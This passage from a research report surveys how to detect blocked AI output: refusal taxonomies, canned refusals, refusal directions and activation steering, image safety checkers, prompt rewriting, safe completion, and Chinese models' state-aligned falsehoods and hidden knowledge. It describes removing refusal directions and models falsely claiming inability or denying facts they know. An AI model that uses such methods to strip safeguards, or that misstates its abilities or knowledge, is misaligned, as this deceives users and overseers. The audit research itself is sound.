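The scheme also puts very different replies under the same labels. García-Ferrero and colleagues, who studied Chinese models' answers to political questions, describe 12 types of evasive answer. They gave up searching for typical refusal phrases because these models often write a fluent answer that avoids the question. Their list includes ordinary refusals, moral lectures, several kinds of state-aligned framing, extremely vague answers, answers to a much narrower question, and answers that dismiss the question.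 Asked why people call Xi Jinping the "Chairman of Everything", for example, a model might reply that this is not an official title and recommend official sources. The last type is corrupted text, such as endless repetition or an account of 1989 in which peacocks and elephants flood a city.

Under Li and colleagues' rules, the dismissal, the peacocks and a sympathetic reply that gives a crisis line number would all count as indirect non-compliance without a reason. García-Ferrero and colleagues' results don't separate these types either, because their coding model uses the list only to decide whether a reply is a refusal. Some of their rules also require coders to know the cause of a reply. For example, coders must distinguish evasion from "genuine knowledge limitations", but the text alone may not show which one is present.

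Research on politicians faces a similar problem. *PolERo* (2026), a study of Romanian political answers, divides them into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies, with nine finer types. One type is for people who "admit" that they don't know, which takes them at their word. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) calls the same type "claims ignorance", which is safer. It also has a simple rule for changes of subject. A politician who answers a question by remarking that the economy is doing well is dodging it, while one who acknowledges the question before turning to jobs is deflecting. Coders can check for an acknowledgement without guessing at intentions. (In this report's terms both answers are deflections, since neither speaker openly declines.)

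A reply can also refuse and answer at once. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions about images that the images couldn't answer. A fourth model gave each reply one of four main labels: attempted answer, refusal citing missing evidence, refusal citing safety, or refusal citing neither. It added a separate flag to replies that both refused and made a real attempt to answer. Depending on the model and its instructions, between 0.8% and 9.1% of replies had the flag. After further training meant to make the models refuse, as many as 33.2% did. The version with the 33.2% rate refused 84% of the questions by its main labels, which would look like a success without the flag.

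Suresh and colleagues also found that moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed the main label of 21% to 32% of replies. Some replies changed from one kind of refusal to another, even though the image and question stayed the same. This is another reason to treat a model's stated grounds for refusing as part of the output rather than as an explanation of it.

### One record for text and images

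These schemes can be combined into a single record with six fields.

*Form* is the kind of output returned. It can be an error message or notice, a refusal, a claim not to know, an objection to the question, an answer on another subject, an answer on the subject, or unreadable text. Several of these can apply at once, and sometimes there is no output. A separate entry for how much of the requested content is present (none, part or all) lets coders mark replies that both refuse and answer.

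A substitute image can be a notice or placeholder, an intelligible picture, or a broken one. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses a coding model to separate intelligible pictures from broken ones. The model receives several normal pictures from the same generator, then classifies the new image only by whether it still works as a picture. Differences in content, style or composition don't count as failures. Coders can then record the main subject, style, setting and framing of each intelligible picture, using only what is visible.

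*Sameness across requests* shows whether different requests get the same output. If n outputs fall into groups of identical ones, with n₁, n₂ and so on in each group, the chance that two outputs picked at random are identical is

[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

The catalogue should record the chance that two outputs picked at random are the same, rather than the word "canned", because a trained model's refusals can be nearly uniform too. For GPT-4o's 144 refusals without a reason, this chance is at least 0.52. Pictures are almost never identical, so coders can group them by main subject. If 18 of 20 requests for different breeds of dog produce a cat, and the other two produce a chair and a tree, the figure is 0.81.

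*Distance in meaning from the request* can be calculated with a program that turns each text or picture into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar lists. For the lists a and b, a common measure of distance is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The number means little by itself. A refusal that repeats the request word for word will be close to it, so the investigator needs to compare it with the distances of ordinary answers and ordinary refusals.

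*Stated reason* has the four options from Li and colleagues and a fifth, "missing evidence", from Suresh and colleagues. Coders should copy out the words they relied on.

The *Truth* field needs two entries, one for false statements and one for important omissions, such as the accusations missing from the biography of Stalin. The investigator should list the expected facts before reading the replies. Otherwise, they may be tempted to add whatever a suspicious reply lacks to the list. This field will often be empty for pictures, since most make no factual claims.

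*Signs that the subject was recognised* are details about the blocked subject that the request didn't contain, so repeating the user's words doesn't count. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a fake login page that captures people's passwords, and the model declines because this would be phishing. The user never mentioned phishing, so the model had connected the request with something it knew.

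Coders shouldn't know which model produced an output or what kind of block the investigator suspects. They should also code the control outputs, mixed in with the rest, so that they look equally hard for signs of blocking in every output.

### Three invented examples

Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of "Northbound", a copyrighted song. The model refuses but describes the song correctly: "I can't provide the lyrics to that song. It's about a sailor coming home after a war, and the chorus repeats the line 'keep a lamp for me'."

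Another user asks why Mayor Lorne was convicted of fraud. The conviction is real, but the reply is: "That is incorrect. Mayor Lorne has led the city for twelve years and rebuilt the harbour after the flood. Please consult the city's official website."

A third user asks an image generator for a dog catching a frisbee on a beach. The picture shows a beach with a red frisbee in the air, a brown blur below it and a line of paw prints in the sand.

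Suppose the investigator also sent 19 similar requests in each case. One coder might fill in the record like this:

| Field | Song | Mayor | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Refusal, then answer on the subject | Objection to the question, then answer on another subject | Intelligible picture |
| Requested content | Part (one line) | None | Part (beach and frisbee) |
| Sameness | First sentence also in 11 of 19 other replies | Last sentence also in 8 of 19 other replies | Similar blur in 3 of 19 other pictures |
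| Distance from the request | Small | Medium | Small |
| Stated reason | None | None | None |
| Truth | Nothing false | Denial is false; conviction left out | Not applicable |
| Signs of recognition | Story and chorus | None | Paw prints |

A second coder could reasonably disagree about each output. For the song, the coders might disagree about whether one quoted line counts as lyrics or only as part of the description. A codebook rule that any line quoted word for word counts as lyrics could settle this. The coders might also disagree about sameness, since the first sentence is a template and the rest is unique to this song. Coding sameness sentence by sentence would record this difference.

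In the mayor example, the second coder might read "That is incorrect" as the reason for not answering. The scheme has no label for this, so the coders would have to add one or agree that an objection to the question belongs only under form. They could also disagree about recognition. The details about the harbour and the flood show that the model has information about the mayor, but the reply contains no details about the conviction, which is the blocked subject. A model might deny any accusation in the same words. The codebook therefore has to name the conviction, not the mayor, as the blocked subject.

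The picture is the hardest to code. The second coder might call it broken because of the blur, and comparing it with normal pictures from the same generator may not resolve this if those also contain blurred objects. Its distance from the request depends on what the coders compare. The whole picture is close because it includes the beach and frisbee, but the blur is far from a dog, so the record should have a separate distance for the missing object. The second coder might also see the paw prints as only dents in the sand, or point out that beaches often have paw prints. Coders could generate pictures from "a frisbee on a beach" to check how often paw prints appear when nobody has asked for a dog.

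When coders settle disagreements like these, they should keep their original labels as well, because kappa has to be calculated from the labels they chose independently.

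## Reading refusals, error messages and placeholder images

Refusals, error messages and placeholder pictures are the easiest substitutes to notice because they don't look like answers. Their form also gives clues about where the block is, though some of these clues are weaker than they seem.

### Errors, canned refusals and generated refusals

Noels and colleagues call a refusal canned if the model gives it word for word in reply to clearly different requests, and generated if it is neither canned nor an error message. They attribute error messages and canned refusals to an external filter, and generated refusals to the model's training.

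The researchers applied these labels to answers about 2,371 political figures, including politicians, diplomats, activists and soldiers. The models, two of them versions of Gemini, came from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, and answered in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages they supported. Another language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary and classified it as a match, a description of somebody else or a refusal. Errors and canned refusals were simpler to find. The researchers checked the software's logs for errors and counted identical replies to find canned refusals.

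Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, gave canned refusals, as the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan rarely did. Every model gave some generated refusals, and YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral gave the most.

The evidence about errors is fairly good because developers can turn off most of Gemini's filters through its API. The original answers came from Gemini with those filters off. Noels and colleagues repeated the questions with the default settings, which app users can't change, and got far more errors. The two runs used different versions of Gemini, which may explain part of the difference, but the filters are the obvious explanation for most of it.

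The only evidence that a refusal is canned is its wording. When asked about the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, DeepSeek replied that it couldn't answer and that it was an assistant "created by DeepSeek to be helpful and harmless". That sounds like a stored message, but Noels and colleagues don't list DeepSeek among the models that give canned refusals, so the sentence apparently didn't recur often enough to meet their threshold. With a lower threshold, the same reply would have counted as canned and been attributed to a filter instead of the model. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of threshold may introduce ambiguity.

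Some of the replies labelled as refusals weren't refusals. Gemini's reply about Michael Collins, for example, noted that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut. YandexGPT answered a question about Hunter Biden by saying that many websites cover the topic and linking to a search page, which is closer to a deflection.

Several models refused most often when asked about people from their developer's own country. DeepSeek and Qwen did so for Chinese figures, GigaChat and YandexGPT for Russian ones, and Gemini with its default filters for people from the United States and other developed countries. This pattern suggests what the developers wanted to avoid, but either a filter or refusal training could produce it.

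### Refusal or omission

Noels and colleagues also measured what the models left out when they did answer. Another model checked each answer against a list of international crimes, human rights and UN development goals, recording whether it described the person as advancing each item, harming it, both or neither. If at least 80% of the models that described the person made the same point, they counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission.

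In the English answers, the models agreed in accusing 310 people from one group of developed countries of at least one crime. GPT-4o omitted any such accusation for 9% of them. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit more than the others.

The paper concludes that providers usually show many refusals or many omissions, but rarely both. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them, while YandexGPT was an exception and often did both. This split may arise because a filter stops a whole reply and can't easily turn a damning biography into a fluent, harmless one. A service that relies on filters would therefore tend to refuse, while one that relies on training could either refuse or omit information.

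The omission rates are too uncertain to support much more than that. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT wrote shorter answers on average, which the analysis doesn't adjust for. The models agreed on an accusation or a point of praise for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures, so a single person changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. The panel was mostly Western, which may exaggerate the omissions of the non-Western models.

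### When training produces identical wording

Training can also make refusals nearly identical, which weakens the argument that canned refusals come from a separate filter. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven open models run on the researchers' own computers, where no commercial service could have added a filter. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of 100 plainly harmful requests when it always picked the most probable token, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". On a larger and more varied set of requests, a list of known refusal openings matched all but 2.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. About a fifth of Qwen's refusals on that set began in some other way, so the uniformity depends on the requests as well as the model.

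Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Refuse without Refusal* where stock refusal openings can come from. They trained models that had no previous training in following instructions on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. In one version, each refusal began with a stock statement and then gave reasons. The resulting Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a house or how to blow up a balloon, beginning both replies with "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information on how to".

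The stock statement in the training examples seems to have caused the reply about the balloon. There was no filter, though anyone who saw only that reply would probably suspect a crude one that searches for "blow up". When Kim and Kim removed the statement and kept the reasons, the model answered 71% of the harmless questions in a test of requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 39%. In two tests of harmful requests, it still complied with only 2% and 6%.

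Removing the statement also changed how refusals were worded. When the second model was asked about blowing up a house, its reply began "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and recommended professional help for problems with the home. The reply contained no explicit refusal, so a reader might take it for a lecture or a deflection.

A shared opening is therefore poor evidence for a filter. If a model starts 87 of 91 refusals the same way, the chance that twenty refusals in a row all start that way is

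(87/91)²⁰ ≈ 0.41

so even a filter that always sends the same words is only about two and a half times as likely to produce this result. Twenty replies that match from beginning to end are much better evidence. Even GPT-4o, with its one sentence for 72% of refusals without a reason, would use that sentence twenty times in a row only about 0.14% of the time. With three refusals instead of twenty, the figure is 37%.

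These calculations treat the replies as independent, but a model may well use the same sentence more consistently within one subject, so the requests should come from different subjects. Even then, matching sentences can't rule out that a developer trained the model to give one exact sentence every time. Some unlearning methods do train a fixed reply.

### Changing the temperature

A stored message stays the same at any temperature, while a refusal the model composes should vary more as the temperature rises. Howard and colleagues measured this with 1,019 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused when it always chose the most probable token. They collected ten replies to each at three temperatures.

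| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a conventional opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with another common phrase, such as "I'm here to" | 12.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Acknowledgement, then a refusal | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Refusal in other words | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Not a refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Unreadable or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

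When the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the model still refused almost as often, but in more varied words. Its overall refusal rate fell only from 95.6% to 92.5% of replies, while conventional refusal openings became about a third less common.

If a service lets users set the temperature and its refusals change in this way, the text almost certainly comes from a model. Refusals that stay the same are harder to interpret, partly because of a technique that Howard and colleagues developed. Their program first generates the model's most probable reply. If that reply is a refusal, the program returns it. Otherwise, it discards the reply and generates a new one at the temperature the user chose. A service that used this program would send the same refusal to the same request at every temperature, even though the refusal came from training, so the investigator needs to vary the request as well.

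Howard and colleagues mention filters that score a reply while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway. If text breaks off or disappears after it has started to arrive, such a filter is a likely cause, unless the reply had reached its maximum length. The language of a refusal may also help identify its source, because models usually reply in the user's language, whereas a stored message exists only in the languages somebody translated it into. A refusal that mentions details of the request can't be a fixed message, although a second model acting as a filter could have written it.

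### What happens inside a model that refuses

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the refusal inside it. They treat the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a refusal direction, researchers record the activations for a set of requests that the model should refuse and for a set of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

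r = average activation (requests to refuse) − average activation (harmless requests)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that one direction in a model's activations, r, seemed to act as a general switch for refusal. Adding r made the model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

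Later work found more structure, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multiple languages, describes two of the results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse, so it can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse in the same way for different reasons. They collected 11 sets of requests that a model might decline. Some were about crime, hate speech or professional advice. Others asked for things a language model can't do, treated it as a person with a body, or were too incomplete to answer. The last set contained harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each set they calculated a refusal direction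 from 32 requests of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, or roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so these directions are clearly related but not identical. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for impossible or incomplete requests.

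Joad and colleagues then steered three open models by adding a multiple of each direction while the models replied:

new activation = old activation + α · r

where α sets the strength. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised its refusals to between 92% and 100% of the harmful requests and between 93% and 100% of the harmless ones.

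The wording of the refusals, however, depended on which direction was used. The direction from requests that treated the model as a person produced replies about not being human. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those from impossible or unanswerable requests produced claims that the task was impossible or that the model could not act. Directions from harmful requests produced moral judgements or warnings about danger and the law. Joad and colleagues conclude that the choice of direction affects how a model refuses more than whether it refuses.

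This conclusion holds only roughly. When steering is strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything, the refusal rates can't differ much. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering, and found that the directions for incomplete and impossible requests took effect a little more gradually but with the same trade-off between useful and mistaken refusals. The direction for incomplete requests barely changed how often Qwen refused. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30–50% of the requests that were impossible, incomplete or addressed to a person. Different kinds of refusal therefore share only part of their mechanism.

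### Whether to believe "I am unable to"

The steering experiments are grounds for caution about the reasons stated in refusals. The requests and the model's knowledge stayed the same, but its refusals could describe a task as impossible or immoral depending on which vector the researchers added to its activations. A model can therefore produce a claim of inability when it is able to do what the user asked.

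The balloon example shows the same thing without steering. When asked how to inflate a balloon, the model wrote that it couldn't explain anything that might cause harm. Another copy of the same original model, trained on reasons without stock statements, gave the instructions. The first model almost certainly had this knowledge too. "Cannot" was part of a phrase it had learned, and the reason that followed made no sense for the request.

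The decision to refuse also seems to come before the wording. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a refusal from the activations at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. Given one request that the model refused and one that it didn't, the classifier scored the refused one higher more than 99% of the time in all seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" became the most probable next word only at layer 22 or 23 of 28. The activations could also contain the model's reasons for refusing, so this doesn't prove that the model makes them up afterwards.

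Still, the reason a model gives for refusing is some evidence of the actual cause. Steering is an artificial intervention, and Joad and colleagues derived the direction for impossible tasks from requests that really were impossible. In normal use, a model probably says "I can't play music" mainly when someone asks it to play music. Claims of incapacity also made up only 1% of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, so refusal training doesn't usually produce them in response to harmful requests. A specific claim such as "I have no access to recent news" is therefore better evidence of inability than "I can't help with that", which gives no reason.

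An easy way to check a claim of inability is to send a harmless request that needs the same ability. If a model responds that it can't write code and then writes a sorting program, the claim was false. A claim of not knowing a fact is harder to check, because a model may have learned a great deal about a politician's career and nothing about one particular scandal.

Even a real refusal with a sensible reason may not come from refusal training. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models refused a substantial share of requests before they were trained as assistants. The refusal directions found in trained assistants also worked in these models, which suggests that later training strengthens an existing behaviour. "No block" therefore remains a possible explanation for some refusals.

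### Black pictures and replacement pictures

Image generators don't produce written explanations, so a service that blocks a picture often sends a placeholder. The open generator Stable Diffusion came with a script that shows how this can work. In the copy that Hugging Face user Juno360219 posted as *replace*, the generator first finishes each picture. A separate program, the safety checker, then examines the picture. If the checker flags a problem, the script substitutes a file called "rick.jpeg" (presumably a joke about the singer Rick Astley). The script saves nothing until these steps are done.

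*safety checker*, a copy of the checking program, shows how it decides. It compares the picture with a list of unwanted concepts and calculates for each one

score = cosine similarity (picture, concept) − threshold + adjustment

If any score is above zero, the checker turns every pixel black and logs a warning that includes the words "A black image will be returned instead." With this version of the checker, the script would replace the black picture with its joke image, or leave it black if the joke file were missing from its folder. The same block can therefore produce two different placeholders.

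Either placeholder, even a black picture, is evidence that the generator can still draw the subject. The checker runs only on finished pictures, so the generator must have drawn one that resembled an unwanted concept.

A placeholder doesn't prove that the picture contained anything forbidden, because the built-in checker can block pictures that only slightly resemble forbidden content. Boykis (2022) describes getting a black box for a prompt that involved dolphins. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) left the checker out of its evaluation because it raised too many false alarms.

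A black picture may not come from the checker. Each picture comes with a flag showing whether the checker found a problem, and in the forum thread *Lesson 10 official topic* one user reports a black picture whose flag was "False". In another thread, *Creation of Images from Text-Prompt (Customized Training)*, a user who had removed the checker still got black pictures, along with a warning about an invalid value when the program converted its numbers into colours. This suggests a calculation error rather than a block. The investigator should save the flag and any warnings with the picture, because the picture looks the same in all these cases.

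Repeating the prompt with different random starting noise can help locate a filter. A checker that examines finished pictures may flag some and pass others, while a filter that reads only the prompt should give the same result each time. If every picture is black, this test can't distinguish the two, since the generator may draw something that the checker flags every time.

The same generator can also behave differently depending on where people use it. Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, says in its help page *Safety checking* that it turns on a safety checker for people who run the generators SDXL and Flux through its website, including versions that others have trained further. It warns that the checker can be too restrictive. A placeholder on a website like this is therefore evidence about the service, and running the same open model elsewhere without the checker shows what the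 model draws.

### Rewritten prompts

A service can also avoid unwanted pictures by changing the prompt before it reaches the generator. If a user asks for a portrait of a famous actress, the service might pass on "a portrait of a woman in an evening dress". The user then gets a normal picture of a stranger and isn't told that the prompt was changed. The generator might be able to draw the actress, but it never received her name.

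Prompt rewriting is much harder to recognise than a black square, and it looks like concept erasure, which also produces a good picture of something else. The clearest evidence is the rewritten prompt itself, if the service displays it or returns it with the picture. Without it, an investigator can look for details that nobody asked for. If portraits of ten actresses all show an evening dress, a program may have added the dress to the prompts, although the generator may just associate actresses with evening dresses. If the generator's weights are public, the investigator can send it the original prompt directly to find out whether it can still draw the person.

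A language model that rewrites prompts can also refuse a prompt or change its subject. If it refuses, the user sees a refusal even though the image generator never ran.

### Safe completion

Newer language models often give a limited answer where older ones refused. OpenAI calls this safe completion, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to do it. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full and to give general information without practical details on restricted subjects. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else it could do.

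In the second stage of training, each reply earns a reward of

r = h · s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A reply counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, but also if it offers useful alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. Suppose a dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1 (invented numbers). Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer.

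Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. The older model o3, which had ordinary refusal training, answered one version in detail. When the same request was worded more suspiciously, it responded, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The refusal didn't mean that o3 lacked the information. GPT-5 declined to give figures even for the innocent-sounding version, but referred the user to safety regulations and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist.

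To separate the effect of the training from other differences between o3 and GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that were alike except that one was trained to refuse and the other was given safe-completion training. They tested all four models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On clearly malicious requests, the smaller safe-completion model's safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than those of the smaller refusal model. Human reviewers judged 90% of the smaller safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the smaller refusal model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

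This kind of training makes blocks harder for an investigator to see. The scale Yuan and colleagues used gives a bare refusal the lowest helpfulness score, so a model trained towards such a standard will tend to avoid the short, uniform sentences that are easiest to detect. The reward for well-reasoned refusals may also explain why GPT-5.3 gave ethical reasons much more often than GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' study.

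A safe completion can look much like a deflection. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not practical instructions. If the model gives the overview without mentioning that it left anything out, a reader can't tell whether it withheld the details, couldn't produce them or just gave a short answer. The fireworks reply is easier to classify because it began with an explanation of what GPT-5 wouldn't provide.

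Comparing a model's answers to sensitive and harmless questions can help reveal withheld information. If a model describes in detail how locksmiths open a jammed door but gives only generalities about car theft, it is probably holding something back. The questions have to be equally technical and equally common in the training data, or the difference may only reflect the model's knowledge. Asking the model directly whether it has left anything out may also produce an open refusal, though a denial would prove little.

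Under the same policy, the model should also decline if a user announces an intention to cause harm, even when the information itself is allowed. A refusal of such a request therefore doesn't show that the subject is blocked. The investigator needs replies to neutral versions of the question before concluding that it is.

A constructive reply does not have to come from training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes methods that steer a model's activations during text generation, so that it gives an explanation and suggests alternatives instead of just refusing. An operator could add this to a model without changing its weights, and the replies might look much like GPT-5's.

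## Reading deflections, omissions and false statements

A model can also replace blocked content with a fluent answer that omits the facts or gets them wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the facts may not notice. The best-documented examples are Chinese models' answers to political questions. China's rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, which gives researchers good reason to suspect blocks. Several Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, so researchers can test the models without the filters used in the companies' services.

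### False answers and stock statements

Pan and Xu compared refusals by Chinese and American models and also checked the accuracy of the answers. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct one, which for the journalist Gao Yu were her profession and her arrest. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. The rate was only about 8% for two older Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, but BaiChuan had refused 60% of the questions, which may have left it fewer chances to be wrong.

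The inaccurate answers took three forms, which Pan and Xu call refutation, avoidance and fabrication. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. When asked about internet censorship, a model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

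The reply about Wei goes on to say that everyone should safeguard national security, which gives some hint of why the model produced it. A model with no information about Wei would be unlikely to mention national security, unless the word "activist" was enough to prompt it. The Japanese scientist could easily be an ordinary hallucination. Decades of censorship have removed a great deal of political information from the Chinese internet, so a model trained mostly on Chinese text may have learned little of it.

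DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes leaves a better clue to a block by skipping the reasoning it normally writes out before it answers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, for which R1 did this. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement praising China or its policies and openly refused the other 2.7%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification will surely come.

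To find blocks specific to R1, Naseh and colleagues discarded any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They had first looked at an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of those, many because the requests were harmful in any country. Anyone who tested only R1 on that set would have mistaken a lot of ordinary safety training for political censorship.

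R1 behaves this way even when people run it on their own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't be the whole explanation. One of its refusals describes R1 as an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses" and closely resembles the DeepSeek reply about Liu Xiaobo that Noels and colleagues recorded. Although that reply reads like a stored message, it therefore probably came from the model too.

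The missing reasoning suggests that R1 learned the stock statements in later training rather than from the texts it was first trained on. One-sided texts could leave R1 with only the official view of Taiwan, but they wouldn't obviously stop it from reasoning its way to that view. Training on examples that pair such questions with ready-made answers might stop it from reasoning. The 97.3% figure doesn't show how R1 usually handles Chinese politics, because Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that produced one of these two patterns and left out any where R1 reasoned first and then gave a slanted answer.

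### Suppressed and unknown facts

A model can suppress only facts it has learned. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied this with two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong.

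To list the facts that a good answer to each question might contain, they put the question 20 times to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which answers freely on these subjects, and split its replies into single claims. They kept claims that appeared in at least three replies and that another model judged correct, which left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. They then collected ten replies to each question from each Qwen model and used a model to mark every fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. A fact that a reply addressed only vaguely counted as missing, so a contradiction had to be explicit.

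| Measure | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned in an average reply | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
| Replies that contradict at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Facts mentioned more often than contradicted, over ten replies | 68.8% | 26.5% | 97.8% |
| Facts contradicted more often than mentioned | 22.2% | 43.8% | 0.8% |
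| Facts never mentioned or contradicted | 9.0% | 29.8% | 1.4% |

Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and chose those on which Qwen3-32B had scored lowest for accuracy, so these rates don't describe how the Qwen models answer political questions in general. A false answer scored 0 and a refusal 50, which made them more likely to choose questions that the model answered falsely than ones it refused. This is partly why there are many false answers and few refusals. GPT-4.1 mini's score is high partly because the facts came from its own replies.

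A single reply from Qwen3-32B mentions 45% of the facts on average, but across ten replies the model gets 69% of the facts right more often than it gets them wrong. The model may well know a fact even if a single reply omits it.

The smaller model never mentioned 30% of the facts, so its ordinary replies can't show whether it knew them. Casademunt and colleagues ran further tests that gave it no information about these subjects, and the share of facts it stated correctly rose from 26% to as much as 73%. The model therefore knew many facts that it didn't normally reveal. The tests don't show whether it knew the other 27%.

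A correct answer can also be a guess. Anyone could guess that the police detained protesters after a crackdown. It is much harder to guess that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. A model that picked at random from 20 plausible years in each reply would have only about a 1% chance of being right at least three times in ten replies. An investigator should therefore look for correct answers on names, dates and numbers.

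### Comparing similar models

Another way to tell suppression from ignorance is to put the same question to a similar model without the block. If that model can't answer either, the fact may just be obscure. Casademunt and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini partly because its abilities are similar to those of the Qwen models, but it was trained on different texts. Adding less sensitive questions about China, as Pan and Xu did, can help rule out a general lack of knowledge about the country, but not the effect of censored training text, because censors delete accounts of Tiananmen and keep texts about poets and rivers.

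A model closely related to the suspect model makes a better comparison. DeepSeek has published a version of Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's outputs. Casademunt and colleagues considered using this model but dropped it because it produced falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest this is because the original Llama had no such censorship. If so, training Llama on R1's outputs was not enough to make it reproduce most of the false answers.

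### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the Qwen models could tell which of their replies were untruthful. They kept only replies that were clearly good or clearly poor by their measures. They then showed each model its own replies as if another model had written them, and asked it to judge their accuracy.

Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of the untruthful replies and only 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better on the same replies, flagging 90% and 6%. The smaller Qwen model flagged 96% of its untruthful replies, but also 29% of the truthful ones.

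Asking a model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate worked less well. Qwen3-32B reported inaccuracies in 78% of its untruthful replies and 27% of its truthful ones. The smaller model showed the reverse pattern, reporting them in 21% of its untruthful replies and 52% of its truthful ones. An investigator who relied on these reports would have concluded that the smaller model believed its false answers.

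Even a correct verdict doesn't prove that the model knows what happened. It may only have noticed that a reply was evasive or sounded like a government press release. Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations to separate untruthful replies from truthful ones. The probes' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of reply, was 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model, which the researchers take as evidence that the models do more than notice such surface cues.

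But the same probes were poor at detecting falsehood elsewhere. When given a true and a false answer to an ordinary factual question, they scored the false one higher 61% of the time in the larger model and 53% in the smaller, where chance is 50%. The probes were therefore probably detecting something other than truth in the censored replies. A stricter test would use single claims in neutral language, such as "Li Hongzhi left China in 1996" and the same sentence with other years, so that the probes couldn't rely on differences in style.

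### An audit of picture descriptions

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for slanted answers in vision-language models, which can describe and discuss pictures. They tested seven Chinese models, one French model (Pixtral) and one American model (Llama). Most of the 21,708 replies describe photographs of politically sensitive subjects or closely related ones, in Chinese or English. In some trials the models saw no picture and were asked to introduce a named person or event.

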